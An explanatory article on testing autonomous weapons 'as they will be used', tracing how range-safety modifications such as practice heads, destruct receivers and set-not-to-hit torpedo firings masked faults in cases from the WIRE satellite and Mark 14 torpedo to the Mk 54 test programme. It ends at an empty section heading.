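# Testing autonomous weapons as they will be used, when range safety requires changing them

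## The rule, and what range safety adds to a weapon under test

"Test as you fly" (also "test like you fly") is the aerospace engineering rule that a system should be tested in the configuration, conditions and sequence in which it will be used. The rule developed in work on satellites and launch vehicles, which nobody can bring back for repair. American law requires similar testing of weapons before the armed forces buy them in quantity.

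Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched them on, are hard to test as they will be used. Range staff must protect crews, ships and neighbours, so engineers change the weapon before the test. They fit a receiver that can destroy it on command, replace the warhead with a dummy, prevent it from approaching a crewed ship, or load software used only for the test. The differences between the weapon as tested and the weapon as fielded are its configuration gap. This gap may include masked behaviours, which are things the fielded weapon can do that the test configuration prevents, interrupts or hides.

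### What "like you fly" covers

The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that advises the US government on space programmes, turned the slogan into a procedure. *Test Like You Fly* (White, 2010) describes how engineers go through every applicable characteristic of a mission and assess how far a ground test can reproduce it. The procedure came out of post-mortems on space missions that had failed since 1990. Many of the lost vehicles had met every stated requirement. Engineers had shaken them, heated them and checked their functions one at a time, but had never operated them on the ground the way controllers would in flight.

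One of White's cases is a commercial Titan rocket that failed to release the Intelsat 603 satellite on 14 March 1990. The previous Titan had carried two satellites, one forward and one aft, but this one carried only one. An engineer's informal change to the separation commands in the draft mission specification never reached the final version, and the hardware group designed wiring that was incompatible with it. The ground test should have exposed the mismatch, but it was a generic test that activated both positions, which the flight did not, so the miswired unit appeared to work.

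White's method sets the phases of a mission against seven attributes and marks, for each pairing, whether a test can reproduce it:

- Environments are the physical surroundings, such as vacuum and heat.
- Configuration is the hardware and software present in that phase.
- Timeline is the order of events, and time (a separate column in White's table) is best read as the running clock and the duration.
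- Concurrency is whatever else is going on at the same moment.
- Initial conditions are the state the system starts from.
- Transactions are the exchanges between its parts and with the ground, such as commands and data.

Most entries in White's sample table read "can", but no ground test can reproduce the configuration of the ascent or the environment in which a satellite first has to find the sun.

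The time-related attributes get the most weight. White argues that conventional test specifications largely ignore them. Some faults, such as a memory leak or a clock that rolls over, show up only when everything runs together for a long time.

Very small details of configuration can matter, too. *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, by Gill, Gurecki and colleagues, describes an engine failure on the Shuttle flight STS-93. Before the flight, technicians had plugged two damaged oxygen tubes in the engine with metal pins and had not fired it again on the ground. A pin came out in flight and damaged the nozzle. Of 19 pins that had come out in earlier ground tests, 18 did so on the first firing, so a single test of the repaired engine would have had a good chance of revealing the problem.

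The rule has always had limits. White's four tenets include "do only smart things with the space system", which excludes tests that engineers know will damage flight hardware. Under another tenet, engineers who cannot test like they fly should worry, or do risk management. In practice they record the departure as an exception and assess the risk it leaves. White also wrote for unmanned spacecraft built in small numbers, and claims only that the principles should carry over to other missions. Weapons are easier to test in one respect, because a programme usually has several and can use some up.

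### WIRE: a fault behind ordinary test equipment

NASA launched the Wide-Field Infrared Explorer (WIRE), a small satellite with a 30-centimetre telescope cooled by solid hydrogen, on 4 March 1999 for a four-month mission. A cover shielded the telescope, and small explosive devices ("pyros") were meant to throw it off later. During the first pass over a ground station, controllers meant only to open a vent when they switched on the pyro electronics box, which arms and fires these devices.

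The box most likely blew the cover off as it powered up, according to NASA's *WIRE Mishap Investigation Board Report* (1999). Heat from the sun and the Earth then reached the hydrogen, and the escaping gas spun the satellite up to sixty revolutions a minute. All the hydrogen was gone within 36 hours of launch.

The fault was in the design of the box, which relied on a reset to put the logic into a safe state at switch-on. The reset could not act until a clock had started, which took some milliseconds. Until then, the chip that held the logic could output almost any signal, and nothing blocked those signals from reaching the firing circuits.

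Engineers at the Space Dynamics Laboratory in Utah, which supplied the instrument, had tested it with live pyros. But they powered the box from a laboratory supply whose voltage took 150 to 200 milliseconds to rise. In flight, a relay connected the box to the spacecraft's battery, and the voltage rose far more abruptly. The slow supply masked the dangerous transient, which lasted about 2 milliseconds. Later tests on an engineering model showed that adding only a relay between the same laboratory supply and the box would have revealed the transient.

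On the assembled spacecraft, the team used a simulator in place of the pyros. For the first 21 milliseconds, ten times the length of the transient, the simulator did not represent the electrical load of a real pyro. Even so, it latched when the box came on, as though it had received a firing signal. The team decided the simulator was too sensitive. The board thought the latching was possibly a sign of the transient that later ended the mission.

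So the team had tested live explosives with the wrong power and the spacecraft with the wrong explosives, but never the combination that would fly. According to NASA's *WIRE case study* (2013), firing live explosives on the complete observatory was impractical, so the team devised a series of piecemeal tests instead. The initial conditions also differed. The chip's behaviour at switch-on depended on how long it had been without power. The flight box had been off for a considerable time before launch, so it started from a different state than a box that technicians switch on and off through a working day.

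The board named the design error as the root cause and the missing peer review as the significant contributing cause. It judged that a reviewer who knew pyro circuits would have found the error on paper, and that the missing end-to-end test was not necessarily a contributing cause by itself. Still, the tests were the remaining chance to catch the error, and they failed in two ways. The slow power supply hid the symptom. The simulator did produce a symptom, but the engineers explained it away because they knew the simulator differed from the real device and could blame the odd reading on that. Weapon testers are tempted to do the same whenever a safety device might have caused what they have just seen.

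### What American law asks of a weapon test

Operational testing is the legal counterpart of "test as you fly". Section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* establishes the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which is also the name of the Director's office). The section defines operational test and evaluation as a field test "under realistic combat conditions", and the evaluation of its results, to determine whether weapons are effective and suitable for use in combat by typical military users. Congress amended the section in December 2025. According to an unofficial copy, PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the amended text keeps the definition word for word and also requires the Director to align operational testing with the objectives of the acquisition system.

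Section 4171 of the same *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate initial production, the first small batches, until it has completed its initial operational test. DOT&E must approve the test plan in writing beforehand. Afterwards it reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that "the items or components actually tested are effective and suitable for combat". An assessment based only on computer models, simulation or programme documents does not count as operational testing.

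Read literally, the words "actually tested" limit the Director's finding to the weapons tested on the range. If engineers had fitted those weapons with practice heads and destruct receivers for safety, the finding covers only weapons modified in that way, and someone still has to argue that it also holds for the unmodified weapons in stock.

The test articles should also be production-representative, meaning built and configured closely enough to the production item for a test result to count for it. Neither section 139 nor section 4171 uses the term, but the idea appears in section 4231 of the same title. When Congress's renumbering took effect in 2022, one purpose of low-rate production under that section was to provide production-configured or representative articles for operational tests. A production torpedo with its warhead removed is plainly representative for testing whether the sonar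 finds the target, but plainly not for testing whether the warhead goes off. The law leaves it to judgment how close is close enough, though section 139 does require DOT&E to assess each year's waivers of, and deviations from, test requirements, which is the closest the statute comes to a register of exceptions.

Some new programmes can now bypass section 4171. Section 218 of Public Law 119-60, which PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reprints among the notes to section 4171, orders the Pentagon to create an alternative test pathway and exempts programmes on it from initial operational testing. It applies to programmes designated by the Secretary of Defense and to those "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after 18 December 2025. DOT&E keeps full access to the raw data and evaluates it independently, but may not require a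 particular test plan or advance approval of one. Depending on what counts as covered hardware, an autonomous weapon begun in 2026 could well fall under this provision, in which case section 4171 would not require a final test under realistic conditions.

DOT&E also has fewer people to oversee tests. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises a Government Accountability Office audit, which found that an order of May 2025 cut the office from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30. The number had partly recovered, to 45, by that September. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled others. The auditors reported a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

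Outsiders can check less than they could before 30 July 2026, when DOT&E restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). The Pentagon said it did so because adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports' scattered details into profiles of American vulnerabilities.

### Why a range cannot let an autonomous weapon run free

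The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes a weapon that a person supervises and can stop, if it can attack without further input from that person. The definition does not depend on machine learning. The directive classes some homing munitions as only semi-autonomous when the operator has chosen the target and tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only that target. This distinction matters less to a range safety officer than it might to a lawyer, because a homing weapon of either class may pursue whatever its sensor picks out.

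Before a firing, range safety staff calculate where the vehicle or its debris could come down if something goes wrong, and they keep people out of that area. For an artillery shell, the calculation is mostly ballistics. For a guided missile aimed at a fixed point, the staff also account for the ways its controls might fail. This makes the hazard area larger, but it still surrounds a planned path.

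An autonomous weapon's path depends on what its sensors detect and how its software interprets the data, so the hazard area has to cover everything within reach that the weapon might mistake for a target. On a working range, that could include the boat waiting to recover it and the ship that launched it. The staff can't justify a smaller area by assuming that the weapon will tell a recovery boat from an enemy vessel. That safety case would be circular, because the test is partly meant to find out whether the weapon can do so. They need some protection that works even if the weapon misidentifies a target.

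That protection usually restores some form of the outside intervention whose absence makes the weapon autonomous. A person or an independent device is given a stop command, or engineers decide in advance where the weapon may not go. Some fielded weapons already have such controls, and for them the gap between testing and use is smaller. If the crew of a supervised weapon can abort an attack in combat, the test loses little realism when a range officer holds the same command, provided it works the same way and the officer uses it no more readily than the crew would. Range officers will probably be quicker to use it, since they are responsible for people on the range and have no enemy to stop.

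### Five kinds of change

Engineers can make a weapon safe enough to test in five ways, and each can mask something different:

1. They replace a part, most obviously the warhead, with a practice head that holds instruments or ballast. This can mask a fault in the fuze or the arming sequence, or in anything else that matters only in the last moments of an attack.
2. They add an authority that can override the weapon, such as a flight termination system (equipment that destroys or disables a vehicle leaving its safe area) or a watchdog (test software that takes control when the weapon breaks a preset limit). This can mask everything the weapon would have done after the override, including any recovery from its own mistake.
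3. They restrict its conduct, with limits on speed or depth, say, or on how near it may come to a ship. This can mask the weapon's behaviour in the excluded region, which may be where it would do most of its fighting.
4. They supply information that the weapon would not have in combat, for example the position of its target or the boundaries of an area to avoid. This can mask a failure to find or recognise things for itself.
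5. They alter the software. This can mask any behaviour that exists only in the fielded version, down to timing faults that the extra test code happens to suppress.

Safety measures often fall under more than one heading. A boundary that the weapon must not cross restricts its conduct, and it also gives the weapon information if engineers load the coordinates into its map. If the weapon needs a special software build to stay within the boundary, its software differs too. Separating these effects is useful even when a single device produces all of them, because evidence that resolves one may not resolve the others. For example, firing the fuze in a laboratory can make up for the use of a practice head, but it doesn't show how the coordinates added to the map affected the test.

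The effect of a change also depends on when it acts. A speed limit applies from launch to recovery, whereas a termination receiver that never gets its command has little effect on most of a run beyond its weight, its power draw and the space it takes up. An added device can also create behaviour as well as hide it. If a faulty monitor aborts a sound run, the record shows a failure that the fielded weapon, which has no monitor, could not have had.

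All five kinds change the weapon or what it has to work with. Testers may also change its environment, such as by clearing other ships from a stretch of sea or firing a missile at an old hull with nobody aboard. WIRE was mostly a case of a changed environment, because the pyro box tested was representative of what would fly, but its input power and output load were different. The two legal demands follow roughly the same division, with realistic combat conditions covering the environment and production-representative articles covering the weapon.

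Many shortcomings in the test environment have nothing to do with safety. Targets are expensive, the weather may be calm on the day, and a navy may not want to reveal its best jamming to anyone listening. Safety rules impose others, above all the distance a live weapon must keep from people, and these raise the same difficulty as modifying the weapon. But they are sometimes easier to fix. A second trial elsewhere, with a different target or in busier water, can supply what the first lacked, whereas a weapon that needs a special software build to be safe will need it on the next range too.

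## Torpedoes fired so as not to hit

Navies had this problem long before weapons contained computers. Torpedoes and ships are expensive, so peacetime crews usually fire torpedoes so that they will not hit. Captain Ralph Enos, who ran the US Navy's Mk 48 torpedo project in the 1970s, considers this probably the most serious problem in test-firing torpedoes. The American Mark 14 of the Second World War shows how much a navy can overlook as a result. The Mk 54, which the US Navy uses against submarines today, finds its target and homes on it by itself. Since 2004 its testers have lacked a realistic submarine target that it can safely hit.

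### The Mark 14's three faults

The Mark 14, a 21-foot torpedo, ran on a preset course at a preset depth and could not home on a target. A gyroscope steered it, and a pressure-sensing device held its depth. Its Mark 6 exploder could set off the warhead in two ways. In contact mode, a firing pin struck a cap when the torpedo hit a hull. In magnetic mode, the exploder reacted to a steel ship's distortion of the Earth's magnetic field and set off the charge underneath the ship. The gas bubble lifted the hull and then left it unsupported, which could break a smaller ship in two. One torpedo under the keel might do as much damage as three or four against the side, but only if it ran at the right depth. If it ran too deep, the magnetic distortion might be too weak to set it off.

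Peacetime firings tested very little of this. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, an article by a former commander of US submarine forces, describes the exercise head that crews fitted in place of the warhead. It held water instead of explosive and expelled the water at the end of the run, so that the $10,000 torpedo floated up for recovery. Crews also set the torpedo to run deep enough to pass under the target ship. The Navy had replaced a part and restricted what the weapon could do, two of the changes that ranges still make. Observers followed the wake to judge the aim. Enos writes that nobody knew or cared how deep a practice torpedo ran, because depth control had been one of the most reliable features of torpedoes.

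The Navy tested the magnetic exploder on a real ship once. The test succeeded, and the Navy then kept the design secret. Submarines did not receive the exploder until the summer of 1941, and at first the Navy let only commanding officers and torpedo officers know how it worked.

Crews of the first submarines back from patrol in December 1941 complained that their torpedoes were running too deep. The submarine commands suspected poor shooting. The Bureau of Ordnance, which had itself designed, tested and accepted the torpedo, rejected the complaints and ran no new tests.

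In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, the new commander of the submarines in Western Australia, arranged a test with a net at Albany. USS Skipjack fired at the net from 850 yards with a torpedo set to run at 10 feet, and the torpedo cut a hole at 25 feet. Several more shots gave similar results, and Enos puts the average error at 11 feet. The Bureau objected that the test torpedoes were not trimmed, or balanced, like live ones. Lockwood reran the test with more care and got the same result. After more than a month of argument, and a letter from the commander-in-chief of the US Fleet, the Bureau conceded an average error of 10 feet.

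Once the Navy corrected the depth, it discovered how many torpedoes were exploding too early. They now ran nearer the surface, where waves could shake the delicate magnetic exploder and set it off. A torpedo set shallower than the target's keel also entered the ship's magnetic field before reaching its side, and could explode about 50 feet short. This looked like a perfect hit through the periscope, because a column of water rose in line with the ship at the expected moment. More than one captain reported sinking a ship that was undamaged. In 1943 Admiral Nimitz ordered the magnetic feature disconnected throughout the Pacific Fleet. The submarines in Australia, by then under another admiral who did not answer to Nimitz, kept it until March 1944.

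Detonation now depended entirely on the contact mode. On 24 July 1943 USS Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a motionless Japanese whale factory ship, and 11 hit without exploding. Lockwood, who had moved to Pearl Harbor, ordered two shots at the underwater cliffs of Kahoolawe, an island in Hawaii. One was a dud. Technicians recovered it and found that the exploder had released its firing pin as designed, but the pin had struck the cap too weakly.

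To reproduce the failure, technicians filled warheads with concrete, fitted real exploders and dropped them 90 feet onto a steel plate. Seven of the first ten failed. When the technicians tilted the plate so that the warhead struck a glancing blow, the exploders always worked. The firing pin had to slide sideways along two guides, and a head-on hit pressed it against them so hard that its spring could not overcome the friction. A lighter pin fixed the fault. USS Barb left Pearl Harbor with 20 modified torpedoes on 30 September 1943, and by mid-October all boats had them.

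The faults came to light in that order because each one hid the next. A torpedo that ran ten feet too deep often passed under the hull without touching it, which left the firing pin untested. If the magnetic exploder also failed, the excess depth was enough to explain why the torpedo had not exploded. Running deep also kept the torpedo away from the waves that could set off the exploder early. Even after crews had corrected the depth, a torpedo that exploded 50 feet from the ship did not test the pin, because it never reached the hull.

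Successful shots added to the confusion, because the contact exploder tended to fail on a square hit, which was supposed to be ideal, and to work on a glancing one. Jolie (1978), in *A Brief History of U.S. Navy Torpedo Development*, credits American submarine torpedoes with 1,314 Japanese ships over the whole war, or 55 per cent of Japan's losses. Jolie wrote for the laboratory that succeeded the Navy's torpedo station and complains of "seemingly endless adverse publicity". Still, the figure helps to explain the delay, since a captain who reported a dud was complaining about a weapon that other captains had used to sink ships.

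None of the tests that exposed these faults required a battle, and the Navy could have run all of them in the 1930s. Dropping a warhead full of concrete onto a plate reproduced the impact that practice firings left out, though in most other respects it was less like combat than a practice firing at sea.

### How much the practice head was to blame

Practice runs with the exercise head never used the exploder, so they could not reveal either of its faults. It is less clear whether the exercise head also masked the depth error. A head lighter than the warhead changes the torpedo's trim and may change its running depth, so a practice torpedo could in principle seem sound while a live one ran deep. The Bureau objected to Lockwood's first test because of a difference of this sort.

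The two accounts of that test disagree about whether the first torpedoes weighed the same as live ones. Enos writes that they did. According to the Council of American Ambassadors article, Lockwood had the exercise head modified only for the rerun, to meet the Bureau's criticism. In both accounts, properly weighted torpedoes ran deep. If the article is right, torpedoes with an unmodified exercise head ran deep as well, so anyone who had hung up a net could have found the error without modifying the head.

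Enos blames the measuring equipment. The Bureau had checked the torpedo's depth before the war, but with a recorder it had miscalibrated, a mistake it discovered much later. Practice torpedoes also had to pass under the target, which removed the other chance of noticing the depth error. A torpedo set to run beneath a ship will do so whether it is on depth or eleven feet too low, and observers would score both runs as good shots. On this evidence, the faulty recorder and the deep setting explain why the error was missed, and the weight of the practice head added little, if anything. The net could show the torpedo's true depth because it did not depend on the Bureau's recorder.

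German torpedoes had much the same trouble at the same stage of their war. In April 1940 a board of inquiry found that both the contact and magnetic exploders were defective and that the gear used to measure depth in test firings had given misleading data. Courts martial convicted senior torpedo officials. Recalibrating the depth settings did not stop the torpedoes from running too deep, and the cause emerged only in January 1942. As the air pressure inside a U-boat rose and fell, a poor seal let pressure build up in the torpedo's depth-keeping chamber. An identical torpedo fresh from the workshop would not have shown this fault because, in White's terms, it would have had the right configuration but the wrong initial conditions.

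Rear Admiral Blandy, who headed the American Bureau for part of the war, conceded that it should have done the work in peacetime. He ordered that the Navy adopt no torpedo device until it had passed tests "under conditions simulating as nearly as possible those which will be encountered in battle". Enos, who quotes the order, thinks nobody can carry it out for a modern anti-submarine torpedo. Testers have to examine such a weapon piece by piece and simulate what they can't observe.

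### Where a homing torpedo has to stop

Setting a torpedo to run deep does not protect the target if the torpedo can follow it in three dimensions and steer up to the hull. Homing torpedoes do this, and their paths are unpredictable even when they are working normally. Starting in 1955 at Dabob Bay in Washington State, the US Navy built ranges with microphones on the seabed to track the torpedo and target together. To prevent a collision, engineers limit the torpedo so that it homes only to a certain distance from the target. The Navy calls this a "set-not-to-hit" firing. In a "set-to-hit" firing, the torpedo is allowed to hit the target.

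A set-not-to-hit firing can show that the torpedo detects its target and closes on it. According to Enos, it does not show whether the torpedo would come near enough to trigger its detonator, whether the detonator would set off the main charge, or whether the explosion would destroy the target. Statisticians would call the result censored, because the observation ended before the outcome could be seen. The Navy also occasionally sinks old ships with live torpedoes, which tests the explosives. But these ships usually sit still on the surface with a noise-maker to attract the torpedo, and they are not realistic targets at all for a weapon like the Mk 46, which attacks only submarines.

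The Mk 54 combines the warhead and propulsion of the Mk 46 with a newer sonar. Aircraft and ships launch it near a suspected submarine, which it then "autonomously seeks and attacks", according to DOT&E's *Mk 54 Lightweight Torpedo Upgrades*. Replacing the warhead with a practice head removes the danger of an explosion, but a heavy object would still hit the submerged submarine's hull or propeller at speed, with a crew inside who cannot get out. The Navy therefore does not allow crewed submarines as targets in set-to-hit firings.

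The safety limits affect more of a test than its last moment. DOT&E reported for fiscal 2012 that the measures to keep an air-dropped Mk 54 from hitting a crewed submarine, and the time needed to run and recover each exercise torpedo, significantly reduced the realism of the tests. Crews in the 1930s would have been familiar with the time constraint. DOT&E suggested a portable tracking range as one way to relax the limits.

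The rules are even stricter for the version that ships launch on a rocket, which they may not fire at crewed submarines at all, according to *Mk 54 Lightweight Torpedo*, an entry in DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2008. The Navy planned to use a small unmanned vehicle, the Mk 30, as the target. Both DOT&E and the Navy's testers thought this would test how the rocket delivered the torpedo, but not how well the torpedo performed after that.

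### A steel target with nobody aboard

The Navy finished the Mk 54's initial operational test in 2004 with inconclusive data on terminal homing, the last phase of the attack. Its testers and DOT&E agreed that the lack of a realistic set-to-hit target was a severe limitation. A follow-on test in August 2006 was supposed to resolve this, but the unmanned target malfunctioned and sank. The Navy spent 2007 discussing whether to salvage it, and the test was still incomplete at the end of fiscal 2008.

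One set-to-hit shot followed in September 2010, at Nanoose in British Columbia. A modified exercise torpedo struck an expendable target and showed that both the impact fuze and the magnetic fuze worked. DOT&E noted in its fiscal 2011 report that the shot did not demonstrate the main explosive. A single success is very little evidence of how often a torpedo will hit, and this torpedo ran older software that the Navy was about to replace with an upgrade that changed both the exploder and the final homing.

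For the upgraded torpedo, the Navy built the Steel Diesel Electric Submarine, an unmanned surrogate for the real threat. The torpedo could run all the way to it, which restored the final approach and impact to the test. But the surrogate was stationary, and its signature (the characteristics by which sensors detect and recognise a vessel) differed from that of the submarine that had prompted the upgrade. DOT&E judged it of limited use for predicting performance against that submarine, but still useful for some questions left over from 2004.

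Crewed American submarines could manoeuvre and evade, but the torpedo had to stop short of them. The Navy could therefore watch a torpedo chase an evading submarine or hit a stationary target, but it could not watch one hit a submarine that was trying to get away. The two kinds of firing together do not fully cover the missing case, because a submarine that turns hard as the torpedo arrives creates a steering problem that neither includes.

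Surrogates can also introduce errors. In a fiscal 2013 review, DOT&E found that one surrogate had portrayed the threat in a way that could have biased the results, so the Navy had to repeat that scenario. Bad weather off Cape Cod limited the repeat to four set-not-to-hit shots at crewed submarines.

### The 77 firings

The upgrade was a response to an urgent request in March 2010 from the Fifth Fleet, which operates in the Middle East, for a way to counter a new submarine threat. In August and September 2011 crews fired 22 upgraded torpedoes at the steel target and at American attack submarines. According to DOT&E, the crews knew almost exactly where the target was, and the Navy had chosen an area with few false contacts and little interference from the seabed. DOT&E concluded that the torpedo had a limited capability under favourable conditions. The Navy issued it to the fleet in January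 2012, two months before the operational test began.

In May 2013, helicopters made seven set-to-hit firings against the steel target off Southern California. P-8A patrol aircraft delivered seven more torpedoes off Cape Cod that September. DOT&E had agreed to spend part of the remaining test budget on these tests to see how well the torpedo homed all the way to a hit. The Navy put off set-to-hit firings against a moving target because it had no suitable target.

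By the time the test ended in January 2014, the Navy had fired 77 weapons from ships, aeroplanes and helicopters. In June the responsible programme executive recommended unrestricted use by the fleet. In September DOT&E judged the torpedo "not operationally effective" in a classified report. DOT&E says in its unclassified summary that the torpedo performed below the required threshold in challenging and realistic scenarios, and that many failure mechanisms were the same as in 2004.

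### Failures the safety rules did not hide

Most of the publicly reported reasons for this verdict came from ordinary firings or from no firing at all. While preparing for the May 2013 test, the Navy's testers found that helicopter crews could not select some required torpedo settings on a combat system that had been in the fleet since 2010. They also found inconsistencies in the crews' manuals and training, some as old as the torpedo. During the test, crews had trouble locating and tracking submarines accurately enough to place the torpedo well. DOT&E recommended that the torpedo search effectively over the whole area where such errors might leave its target. None of these problems depends on whether the torpedo carries a practice head.

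The torpedo also did not perform well enough against submarines using realistic evasion tactics. The targets in the test were crewed American submarines and static surrogates, so the evading ones must have been crewed, and the torpedoes fired at them must have been set not to hit. Such firings are much better at showing that a torpedo doesn't work than that it does, because a torpedo that never finds its target, or loses it on the way, has failed, while one that reaches the stand-off distance has proved only that it can get that far.

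The one exception is a run in which a safety limit stopped the torpedo from searching where it would have in war. The limit may have caused the miss, and an analyst has to rule that out before counting the run as a failure.

The rules did limit what testers could learn about the Mk 54's performance in particular regions of its operating range. DOT&E reported that the Navy had not assessed some realistic scenarios because it lacked surrogates and because of its safety regulations for shooting at crewed submarines. Limited testing in these regions showed that earlier assumptions were not valid, and DOT&E called for dedicated set-to-hit tests there. It left the details to its classified report. To score a set-not-to-hit run as a success, analysts would have had to assume that a torpedo that closes to the stand-off distance will usually go on to hit. Whether that assumption was among those that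 failed is not public.

The warhead is not on either list. A first test of a service weapon, in September 2012, was meant to assess it. In fiscal 2014, DOT&E noted that the Navy's own assessment of the warhead in realistic scenarios further lowered the torpedo's expected performance. Neither a set-not-to-hit firing nor a set-to-hit firing with an exercise head could have revealed this.

Safety explains only part of the gap. The rules forbid hitting a crewed submarine, but not an uncrewed target that moves. By fiscal 2014 the Navy had proposed a moving device that would tow an electronic signal repeater, but had not funded it. It had also built a small mobile submarine surrogate for training, but had no money to validate or operate it. DOT&E was not convinced that either would allow realistic engagements. Still, the Navy had no evasive target partly because it lacked money, and a better-funded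 programme could have learned more under the same safety rules.

### Set-to-hit tests of the newer versions

The Mod 1 version has a new sonar array and processing hardware. In March 2019 the Navy fired it set-to-hit at a stationary surrogate submarine. DOT&E's *MK 54 Lightweight Torpedo and Upgrades* reports that the torpedo could close on and hit a target once it had acquired it, but that there was too little data to judge how well it searched for and acquired targets. In September 2020 aircraft released 13 more Mod 1 torpedoes from high altitude, using a gliding wing kit, and DOT&E still found the data on search and acquisition insufficient.

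In October 2022 the Navy ended the Mod 1's operational test without completing many of the tests in the approved plan. The Navy had not tried the torpedo in acoustically difficult shallow water, where designers expected the new sonar to help most. DOT&E nevertheless judged the Mod 1 operationally effective in April 2023, with no apparent loss of performance compared with the older Mod 0. It judged the torpedo unsuitable for service because its reliability and availability were low.

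This is almost the reverse of the 2014 verdict, which called the upgraded Mod 0 suitable but not effective. DOT&E does not explain in its entry why a torpedo that is merely no worse than the Mod 0 was judged effective. The limited set of scenarios in the newer test may partly explain it. If so, the difference between the verdicts is due as much to the tests as to the torpedoes, and does not by itself show that the torpedo improved.

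The Mod 2, a joint project with Australia, will have a new warhead and a new engine, so evidence about how the older versions behave in the last seconds of an attack will apply to it less well. The test plan that DOT&E approved in January 2023 requires set-to-hit firings in the water. At the end of fiscal 2023 the Navy had not approved a method for these firings, though it planned to begin the operational test in fiscal 2027, a year that began on 1 October 2026. The Aviationist (2026) reported that the maker of the propulsion system had completed a round of tests by August 2025 and that trials of the fully integrated system were to follow later that year.

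DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no separate entry on the Mk 54, but the torpedo remains on the office's oversight list. The heavier Mk 48 came off the list for operational testing in July 2025, and DOT&E did not evaluate the 30 Mk 48s the Navy had fired that May. Because the Mk 54 is still listed, the office can press for the firings in its approved plan.

The same report shows that torpedoes in general still lack a suitable target. The Navy still needs to run set-to-hit tests against submarines that use their full ability to evade, and it is investigating whether submarines about to be decommissioned could serve as targets that move and react. Such a submarine would have to dive, turn and release countermeasures with nobody aboard. It would also be large and nuclear-powered, like all the US Navy's submarines, while DOT&E separately asks for a mobile target that represents a diesel-electric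 submarine. An old submarine could therefore evade, as the steel target could not, but still not sound like a diesel-electric submarine to the torpedo's sonar.

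## Missiles that carry a destruct receiver, and targets that carry a beacon

A torpedo that misses its target usually stops somewhere on the range, but a missile can cross the boundary in seconds and come down on a town. Range staff therefore need to track the missile throughout its flight and be able to end the flight at once. For both purposes, the test missile carries radio equipment that the fielded version doesn't have. In the American missile defence tests that began in 1999, the mock warhead used as the target carried a radio beacon that gave ground controllers its position. Critics argued that the beacon made the interception too easy.

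### A transmitter and a receiver inside the missile

A test missile carries a telemetry transmitter, which sends measurements to the ground, and a flight termination system. The two do different jobs under different rules, but engineers usually treat them as one unit. They often fit it in the warhead's space, because most firings don't need the explosive and a missile has little other room. *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025) describes how a range safety engineer certifies the unit's components, then the assembled module, and finally the module inside the complete missile. If any part of the system fails before launch, the range cancels the launch. If it fails in flight, the range will probably have to terminate the flight.

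One example is the AGM-88 HARM, a missile that homes on enemy radar emissions. HARM won approval for full-rate production in 1983, and production ended in the early 2000s, but a team still builds new telemetry and termination units for test firings. A HARM fired on a range today may therefore carry a unit decades newer than the rest of the missile, and two firings twenty years apart can use different safety equipment even if the missiles are otherwise identical.

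*Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow and Arce, 2008) describes a test of a newer kind of receiver on an AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile that fighters fire at other aircraft. Range staff terminated the missile in flight with an encrypted command, while the standard systems of the time did not use encryption. The programme was partly a response to two flights that termination systems had ended by mistake, one of a Global Hawk reconnaissance drone and one of a target rocket.

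### Termination by command

American military ranges set common rules through the Range Commanders Council. The council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, applies once a range's safety office has decided that a vehicle needs a termination system.

In one common design, a ground station transmits combinations of four tones, labelled A to D, to a receiver in the missile. Tone C runs continuously to show that the link is working. The station arms the system by sending A with C, and terminates the flight by sending A with B. The receiver accepts the terminate command only if the arm command came first. Its output then goes directly to the arming device, and from there to the destruct charge.

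The range safety officer decides whether to send the destruct command, using tracking data and telemetry to judge whether the missile is about to leave its area. Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and its effect. Planners also have to allow for delays in tracking and displays and for the officer's reaction time, so they may have to restrict the flight path more tightly than the real boundary would require.

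A charge can stop a solid rocket motor's thrust by splitting its casing, but termination does not always require an explosion. For an aircraft, it may be enough to move the control surfaces so that the aircraft can no longer glide. Whatever the method, the action must be irrevocable.

Many receivers also have a fail-safe, which terminates the flight if tone C disappears for longer than a preset time. Engineers set that time to suit the vehicle's performance. On a missile with two receivers, they can connect the pair so that neither acts until both have detected a fault. An aircraft with its own autopilot must have a dedicated termination link, and if the link fails, the aircraft must still come down inside the evacuated area. A drone designed to fly its mission in radio silence therefore has to stay in constant radio contact during range tests.

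### Termination without a ground link

An autonomous flight termination system makes the officer's decision on board the missile. Before the flight, planners work out the boundaries and other rules and load them into the unit with a digital signature. During the flight, the unit combines satellite navigation with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, to estimate where the missile is. It checks this estimate against the rules and, if the missile breaks one, terminates the flight without needing a signal from the ground.

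RCC 319 also requires such a unit to act when the vehicle flies erratically or breaks up. The unit must have at least two independent tracking sources, with no gap in tracking longer than three seconds. It may replace the command system only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. According to NASA's *Range Safety Group Sets Sights on Autonomous Flight Systems Policy*, the 2014 edition of RCC 319 had no software requirements of its own for these units, but the 2025 edition has an appendix of them.

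NASA flew its first test unit on a sounding rocket in April 2006. Agte and colleagues report that autonomous systems are now standard on space launches by NASA and the US Space Force, but that the other services have not adopted them. They want missile programmes to adopt them because ordinary radio links become unreliable beyond the horizon, typically 40 to 60 kilometres away. A range can relay the signal through an aircraft, but that requires another crew and more coordination. A relay through a geostationary satellite adds about 240 milliseconds in signal travel time alone, nearly the whole delay that most ranges allow.

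### What the equipment can mask

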